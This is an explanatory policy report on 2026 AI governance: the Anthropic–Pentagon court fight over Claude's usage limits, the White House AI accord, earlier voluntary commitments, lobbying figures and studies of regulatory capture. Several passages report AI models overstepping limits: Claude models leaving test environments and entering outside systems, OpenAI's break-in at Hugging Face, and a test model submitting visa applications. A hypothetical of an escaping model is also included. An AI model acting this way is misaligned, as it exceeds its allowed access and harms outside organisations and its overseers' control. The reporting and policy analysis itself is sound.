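In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague thought the department had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from carrying out government users' requests. There had also been an argument over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The department therefore could not be sure that Claude would work when needed.

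Lin had given such incidents less weight. The refusals she discussed affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

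The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains some of the disagreement between the courts. Under the 2018 law, the department did not need to show that Anthropic was hostile. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and that Congress had other threats in mind. The ruling's breadth is a problem because leading developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, so a future secretary could apply the majority's reasoning to almost any of these companies.

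The wording of the two laws cannot explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. The majority relied on the order of events, in an argument that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department gave it work, and talks continued even after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause. Lin pointed out that the department had accepted the two limits since 2024, and that it punished Anthropic the day after Amodei criticised its position in public.

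The timing doesn't show whether the department was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its criticism, because Amodei rejected the clause and made his criticism in the same statement. But Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", so the company's speech was at least one of his reasons. To know whether it was the decisive reason, a court would need to see how the department treated a developer that refused the same clause quietly.

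On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2010 law is unlawful, but the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, so the department can still keep Claude out of its systems.

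### What the department asked of other developers

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". OpenAI was a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, so his opinion is weak evidence of what it had agreed to.

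The department demanded a clause allowing "any lawful use". The limits under that clause would change whenever the law did, and in practice the department's own lawyers would usually be the first to interpret them. Anthropic's two limits apply even to uses the law permits. The court rulings do not establish what terms OpenAI, Google and xAI finally signed.

If the law allows an agency to buy the location records that phone apps collect, the department's clause would let the agency use a model to combine those records with others and build a file on every resident of a city, provided that each step was legal. Anthropic's terms would prohibit this. Unlike either kind of clause, a technical safety layer blocks requests automatically. It can therefore be stronger than a promise in a contract, but only if it can recognise a prohibited use and the customer cannot switch it off.

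Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

### Who should decide?

Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" were trying to control military operations. In a democracy, the armed forces answer to an elected president and to a legislature that writes the laws and approves spending. Voters can remove those officials but not Amodei. If each supplier set its own limits, what soldiers could do would depend on whose software the military had bought. A company with very different politics could also claim the right to refuse, and forbid the use of its model to defend an ally it disliked, for example.

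Commanders also need to know that their equipment will work. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department could call the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have had to ask a private company for permission.

Anthropic's side of the argument starts from the difference between giving the government orders and declining to help it. A company that refuses to sell a product for one purpose leaves the government free to buy or build another. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also knew more than the department about how Claude behaves and fails, and it would normally be irresponsible for a manufacturer to sell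 a product for a use it doubts is safe.

The claim about surveillance depends more on current law. Permission for "all lawful uses" is most reassuring when legislators have considered those uses and decided which to allow. Much surveillance law dates from a time when agencies could collect far more information than their staff could read. AI removes that limit, so a use can be legal merely because nobody foresaw it. Some researchers fear that a government could use AI to seize or keep power, a risk that would make any remaining limits on surveillance more important.

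Anthropic's refusal did not prevent Congress from acting, and its terms bound only its own customers. This weakens the objection that Congress, rather than a chief executive, should update the law. Congress could end much of the dispute by writing the two limits into law or explicitly rejecting them.

A company's refusal is more like a veto when the government cannot get the same thing elsewhere. While Claude was the only AI system in the classified cloud, Anthropic's refusal could have limited the military's actions for months, and Hegseth's complaint had some merit. Once other developers could replace Anthropic, the refusal mostly meant delay and expense for the department. The democratic argument therefore becomes stronger as fewer companies can build such systems. It justifies replacing Anthropic, and perhaps keeping Claude out of military systems, but not punishing companies that use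 Claude for unrelated work.

### Coercion and dependence

Anthropic kept its limits on how Claude could be used but lost military business, and Hegseth's rule on AI contracts did not change. The department found other suppliers but did not get unrestricted use of Claude.

The government's need for Anthropic's models restrained it to some extent. Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, and Michael kept negotiating after calling the company a threat. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on it. Anthropic submitted news reports to Lin's court indicating that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos. Lin treated this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.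 Officials responsible for cybersecurity may also have needed Mythos more than they cared about Hegseth's dispute. In September Anthropic signed the White House accord on AI while still fighting the administration in court.

Dependence did not stop the government from acting in February. The courts did more to limit the damage. Lin suspended Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, but it had lasted almost a month by then, and law firms were already warning contractors about it.

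Anthropic could also afford to refuse because it had many customers outside government and its revenue was growing quickly. The government's lawyers cited its rising valuation as a sign that the measures had done little harm, while Lin attributed its resilience to her injunction. Both the injunction and the size of its other business probably helped. A start-up that depended on one defence contract could hardly have held out until a judge ruled.

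Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* compares the dispute with Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon AI programme that Google left after its employees protested in 2018. Google lost some military work but kept its other customers. After 2026, a developer that refuses in a similar way risks a much larger loss. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Some may accept a clause they would otherwise have resisted, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

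Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether the government could force a developer to supply a model without its limits. That would be a much greater power than refusing to buy the model.

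## The White House accord of September 2026 and company self-regulation

While Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in court, the rest of the Trump administration was deciding how to check new AI models before the public could use them. AI company leaders proposed several plans. On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed a one-page promise that the companies would police themselves. According to press reports, Mark Zuckerberg had drafted it.

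### The summer of 2026

On 17 June, the heads of leading American AI companies joined the G7 heads of government for a working lunch at their summit in Évian, France. Altman had met prime ministers one at a time in 2023, but this lunch was part of the summit's main agenda. In The Fulcrum's *AI Titans Showed Themselves to Be the World’s New “Power Elite”* (2026), the political scientist Austin Sarat likens the executives to the "power elite" of corporate, military and political leaders that the sociologist C. Wright Mills described in 1956. The executives reportedly asked for an international forum, led by the United States, to set "globally accepted standards for testing". Sarat doesn't name any decision that the G7 leaders changed afterwards, so the lunch is better evidence that the executives had access to the leaders than that they influenced them.

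The federal government had already restricted or delayed access to new models twice that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because officials feared the models would help hackers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls this "improvised regulation". The administration still publicly rejected "an FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but officials privately admitted that they could not leave the companies entirely alone.

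The improvising gradually became a procedure. An executive order of 2 June promised developers less bureaucracy, but the voluntary framework that the administration wrote to support the order lets officials examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials reviewed Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for hacking ability. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". A company that declined would have had to wonder whether the government would restrict its model anyway.

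The White House did not plan to publish the framework. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may have to stay secret, but warns that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". Start-ups would be unable to prepare for a review whose standards they had never seen.

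### Three proposals for outside testing

Within five weeks that summer, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. All three wanted outsiders to test those models before release and the United States to set the terms. Each based his plan partly on an existing regulator.

| Author | Existing model | Who would decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency that could block a release from its first day |
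| Demis Hassabis | FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers | A standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees. Reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling a model |
| Sam Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies, and uses access to models and markets as leverage |

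Hassabis's testing framework won the widest praise. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". It was also easier for a company to accept than Amodei's plan, because at first nobody could stop a release under it. Like Hassabis's framework, the stockbrokers' regulator has the weakness of being funded by the firms it examines, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules.

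Certification could still favour large developers over start-ups, as Axios notes, though all three plans cover only a small class of very capable models. The rivals' agreement is also weak evidence that the plans were good for the public, since all three companies would be part of the certification system. Still, each man was asking for outside checks that could delay his own products.

### What the companies signed

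On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. He then took questions in the driveway for about half an hour while they stood behind him, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The accord's signatories were Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's chips.

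Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Altman was presenting new products at an OpenAI event that day.

The document is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike Altman in 2023, Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it that way too, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

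Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
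2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

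The clause about hacking was an obvious response to incidents at several AI companies. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before any of its models broke into other organisations' computers. If so, OpenAI already had people doing much of what the second layer describes, and their managers ignored them. A direct route from such people to independent directors, which is the most useful idea in the accord, might have helped.

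### What it leaves out

Suppose a model under test reaches the internet and breaks into a payroll company's computers. Under the accord, the developer's controls should detect this, the internal team should find out why the model escaped, and the board committee should be told. The outside auditor should consider the failure in its next assessment, whenever that is. But the accord does not oblige anyone to tell the payroll company, the government or the public, and the developer may keep training the model.

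The accord also does not define a "frontier model" or explain what makes a control "robust". California's SB 53 at least specifies an amount of computing power. Stan (2026) notes in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the accord contains no timeline or penalties. A company that has not hired an auditor by 2028 could therefore say that it is still working on hiring one.

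The accord only calls for each company to "partner with" an auditor, so each company chooses its own. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but those auditors check the accounts against published rules, and a public board inspects the auditors' work. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. AI evaluators have few agreed rules to apply, and the accord leaves it to the companies to write them.

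The board committee would be no more independent at Meta and SpaceX, where it would supervise the person who can vote its members out. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release, a power the accord does not give its own committees.

The accord says, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies promise to carry out the steps whether or not that happens. The steps are the accord's four layers, none of which lets an official stop a dangerous release, so a law that copied the accord word for word would not either.

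### The promises of July 2023

The White House had obtained promises from AI companies before. On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024, but Musk's xAI never signed.

| Commitment in 2023 | Nearest term in the 2026 accord |
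|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models before release to find dangers ("red-teaming") | Internal monitoring. The outsider assesses the controls and need not test the model |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Regular meetings among the companies |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | None |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | None |
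| Develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images | None |
| Publish reports on each major model's abilities, limits and risks | None. Reports go to the board committee |
| Study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | None |
| Use AI to address problems such as disease and climate change | None |

The accord adds the internal checking team, the board committee and the clause about models that hack. These are real additions, because the 2023 text contained almost nothing about who inside a company should make sure it kept its word. But the companies now promise to report their findings to their own directors, whereas in 2023 they promised to tell the public. The auditor's task is also narrower, so an auditor could truthfully report that every control works as designed even if nobody has looked for the ability that makes the model dangerous.

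The companies said in 2023 that their commitments would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations exist, so a company that signed both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord arguably still has to keep both sets of promises. Few people seem to treat the 2023 commitments as still in force. Anthropic removed its list of Biden-era commitments from its website in early 2025 and, after a watchdog group noticed, said it still stood by them.

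Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the first set of commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores show that two years later outsiders could not tell whether most of the signatories had kept that promise. They do not prove that the companies' security was bad, since a sensible company does not publish all its defences.

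Individual cases fit this pattern. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, though the company denied cutting corners. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental, and the commitment covered "significant" public releases, a term vague enough that Google could argue the release didn't qualify.

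The 2023 promises had some value. Outside red-teaming became routine at several of the companies, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a new federal institute test their models. California's legislators later found it easier to require published safety frameworks because the largest developers already had them. Voluntary commitments can make a good practice common, but these did not get the slower companies to catch up.

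### "A constitution" or "a start"

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding" and "a form of protection". He said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". That morning he had promised never to stifle the technology's growth. The comparison is strange because a constitution limits the people in charge and gives others the authority to enforce those limits.

David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei, who signed but stressed that the pact was only "a start". Amodei also said that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". He had asked for an agency that could block a release, but the accord he signed does not mention one. Signing had few downsides for Anthropic, while refusing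 would have started another quarrel with an administration that was already keeping the company out of Pentagon systems.

Outside experts mostly wanted more than self-policing. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was intended to balance innovation and regulation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

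In practice, Sacks and Amodei disagree about what Congress should do next. If legislators accept that the companies have taken care of safety, they can use the accord to argue against a federal law, or for preempting state laws without replacing them. They could instead treat it as a first draft of a law and start with four measures that six companies cannot easily call unworkable.

### Who wrote the rules?

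Critics of AI companies often say that the industry writes its own rules. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang helped gather support.

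According to Stan, Politico confirmed this account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. The sources are anonymous and some may have wanted to give Zuckerberg credit or blame, but two news organisations reached much the same conclusion within a day. The claim that a company leader wrote the rules is therefore mostly right, though officials edited them. Outsiders cannot tell which words the officials changed without seeing the earlier draft.

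The accord's structure also resembles the oversight that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, imposed on Facebook (now Meta) in 2019. The FTC fined the company $5 billion over privacy and ordered it to have internal compliance officers, an independent outside assessor and an independent board committee on privacy. The likeness may be a coincidence, because large companies often organise oversight this way. The accord has the same kind of offices but gives no regulator a role in them, whereas under the 2019 order the FTC can approve or remove the assessor and take the company to court.

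Zuckerberg's contribution probably affected the accord's form more than its strictness. Trump had just ruled out stifling the industry, and his administration had resisted an approval agency all year, so he would probably not have signed a text that created one, whoever wrote it. Public alarm about the hacking incidents, local opposition to data centres and an election five weeks away also gave him reasons to announce something.

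The other companies' proposals make that conclusion harder to accept. By midsummer the heads of three frontier developers wanted outside bodies to set standards and eventually control access to the market. The accord provides for neither. Zuckerberg had not publicly joined them, and his company had fought SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU's code of practice. He told reporters that he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to". A text that needs everyone's signature can be only as strict as the most reluctant signatory allows, and a leader of one of the more reluctant companies drafted this one.

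Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture requires evidence of intention, action and harm. The evidence of intention and action is unusually good here. The evidence of harm is weaker because the accord did not replace any stricter rule, but it would be stronger if Congress or the White House used the accord as a reason to drop a stricter rule.

### Subpoenas and a task force

The government also scrutinized the companies itself. About two days after the signing, the FTC said it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, in an inquiry it had begun in the summer. By mid-October it had subpoenaed both, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

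On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Curi (2026), in *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, says the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. That may be right, given Anthropic's history with the administration. But the FTC also said that people at other, unnamed AI companies had received similar demands, and Anthropic had several incidents of its own to explain.

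The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which gives voluntary promises a little legal weight. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had seen them, the FTC could accuse it of deception. The agency would have much more trouble proving that the controls were not "robust". Vague wording therefore protects the signatories from the FTC, the one federal agency that was already investigating two of them.

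Trump had said he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

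The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to study three kinds of risk: attacks on computers and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and loss of control over models. Trump's 2025 order on that council made Sacks one of its two chairmen, so Sacks, who had already declared the accord a success, was in line to help assess the remaining risks.

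Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches and other failures. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders' first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

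A reporting system would fill one of the accord's largest gaps, but companies may hesitate to use it because of who is in charge. Michael wrote the memo that the Pentagon used to exclude Anthropic. Ferguson's agency is investigating the two companies with the most to report, and could use a frank report as evidence against them. American aviation avoids this problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not punish anyone. Kupor is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores.

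Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan. The government could still restrict a model's release, open an investigation or exclude a supplier, and in 2026 it did all three. Companies had no published standard they could follow to avoid these actions, so good relations with the officials involved became more valuable. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

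## What lobbying records and studies of influence show

People know about Altman's world tour and Zuckerberg's draft of the White House accord because reporters covered them closely. Most attempts to influence AI policy are more routine, such as a paid lobbyist calling a legislative aide or a company answering an agency's request for comments. American and European lobbying registers record some of this work. Researchers have studied more of it by interviewing experts, coding news reports and tracing the evidence that companies send to regulators.

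### Spending in Washington

American law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. The table shows spending in the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars. The first column comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second comes mainly from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Google's second figure is the half-year total in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* minus its first figure.

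| Company | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | 2.9 | about 3.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The older companies spend the most on lobbying, but the newer ones are catching up. Anthropic spent more in these six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). It spent almost as much, $5.8 million, in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 61 percent in a year, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*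 by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

These totals are less exact than they look. POGO also reports a rise of 23 percent over the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for April to June. But Stan's figures for that quarter ($1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI) add up to only $4.4 million. Double counting may explain the gap. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* points out that a company's own report should already include what it paid outside lobbying firms. Those firms report the same fees again, so adding up both kinds of report counts some of the money twice. The growth isn't in doubt, since Stan also reports that Anthropic's spending more than doubled in a year and OpenAI's nearly doubled.

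Other published totals measure different things:

- Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts $20 million in the first quarter of 2026 for 11 companies and their trade associations. Fortune (2026) repeated the figure as if the companies alone had spent it.
- Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counts what lobbying firms earned from work related to AI, almost $130 million in 2025.
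- *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the leading technology and AI companies' total for 2025 at more than $100 million. Meta's share was $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry spent.

All reported federal lobbying in 2025 came to $5.33 billion by LegiList's count, so even Meta accounted for only about half of one percent.

The sums are also tiny next to the companies' revenue. OpenAI reported spending $1.2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, about 0.012 percent of its roughly $10 billion in revenue the following quarter. It could spend ten times as much without investors noticing, so money does not limit how much it lobbies. Lobbying may still be important to OpenAI, because a few well-connected people can hold many meetings on $1.2 million.

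Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. They paid for 307 in the first quarter.

### What the registers leave out

A chief executive's meetings barely appear in American lobbying records. People do not have to register as lobbyists if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their working time for a client. Companies' reports list the subjects they lobbied on and the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted, but not individual officials or dates. Altman had contact with at least 100 members of Congress in 2023, but nobody could reconstruct those contacts from OpenAI's filings.

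The federal totals also exclude lobbying of state governments, which includes most of the lobbying over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Grants to think tanks and gifts to political groups don't count as lobbying either. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, more than eleven times the federal lobbying spending it reported for the first half of that year. Greg and Anna Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million, which was also more than eleven times what OpenAI reported.

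A company's total covers everything it lobbies on. Meta, Google and the other large companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and trade, as Axios notes, so only part of Meta's $5.9 million concerned AI. The totals also don't show which policies a company wanted. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and export controls, and publicly supports tighter rules on both, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Adding Anthropic's spending to Meta's measures how much effort companies put into lobbying, but some of that effort is for opposing policies.

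The European Union's register asks for yearly lobbying costs in bands, which makes them hard to compare with American reports. But senior European Commission officials have to publish their meetings with lobbyists. In 2023, the year negotiators agreed on the AI Act, 77 percent of high-level Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites an expert at a European think tank for this figure, which comes from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The figure shows unequal access, though it counts companies on opposite sides of a question together as industry.

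### Asking the experts

Wei and colleagues studied how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI, and whether the result was regulatory capture. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Thirteen were Americans or people at American institutions, and four were experts from European or British organisations. The researchers did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models.

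| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the US an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories, which can change what they study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of GPT-4 that developers normally published at the time |
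| Status | 7 | Politicians' wish to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting media events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to support like-minded candidates |

A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared this to disputing a military strategy using statistics that only the military can produce. Anyone who accepts those terms has little chance of winning the argument. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

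Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that critics of Altman's licensing proposal emphasised. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades.

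One of the reasons the experts gave no longer holds. An executive at an American think tank said that AI developers were not trying to build such barriers because they had yet to sell their products successfully. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had $27 billion of revenue to protect. The former staffer's explanation for why companies sometimes ask for regulation has held up better. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and OpenAI's 2026 request to strengthen it both fit this explanation.

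Asking experts has limits. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, and people are more likely to mention something they have just read. A channel that came up in 15 interviews is not necessarily stronger than one that came up in seven. The sample did not include company lobbyists, who know most about what they tried and what worked, or anyone who could say what an official would have done otherwise. Wei and colleagues also deliberately left out influence that might benefit the public.

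### One hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in two sets of news articles. They applied a list they had drawn up of 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evading the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

The first set contained 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that the researchers had shared in a private forum. For the second, they searched Google News for articles published around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They kept only Reuters reports, filtered the headlines for words such as "OpenAI", "Musk" and "antitrust", and sampled 75 of the 181 articles that remained.

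Two people read each article separately and labelled the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of 249 instances. Influence over knowledge and debate was the most common category, followed by evading the law. About half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the companies' behaviour, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

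The low initial agreement suggests that capture is hard to recognise in a news report, even with written definitions. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. The 249 instances reflect what reporters covered and what the researchers had already found worth sharing, so they cannot be used to estimate how common each tactic is in the world.

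Some of the labels have little to do with changing policy. A company that broke copyright or privacy law received the label "Disregard existing laws". The accusation is serious, but it is evidence of capture only if the company also got officials to ignore the violation. Other labels, such as the one for governments that adopt the industry's framing, come closer to measuring influence. But an official who says that regulation harms competitiveness may have believed it for decades rather than adopted the view from the industry.

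Birhane and colleagues counted reported attempts at capture and suspicious conduct. They say their study does not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affect regulation. They still ask policymakers to treat the extent of capture as an emergency. They may be right, but the counts can't show that capture is that extensive.

### What companies send to regulators

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's written comments before adopting it. Some scholars fear that companies use this process for "information capture", overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by counting the evidence that different groups cite.

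Researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten federal agencies. They removed comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract citations and the sentences they supported. In a test on 101 comments that the researchers had marked up by hand, the model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations. The researchers matched cited articles to academic databases to find out who wrote them and whether they had passed peer review.

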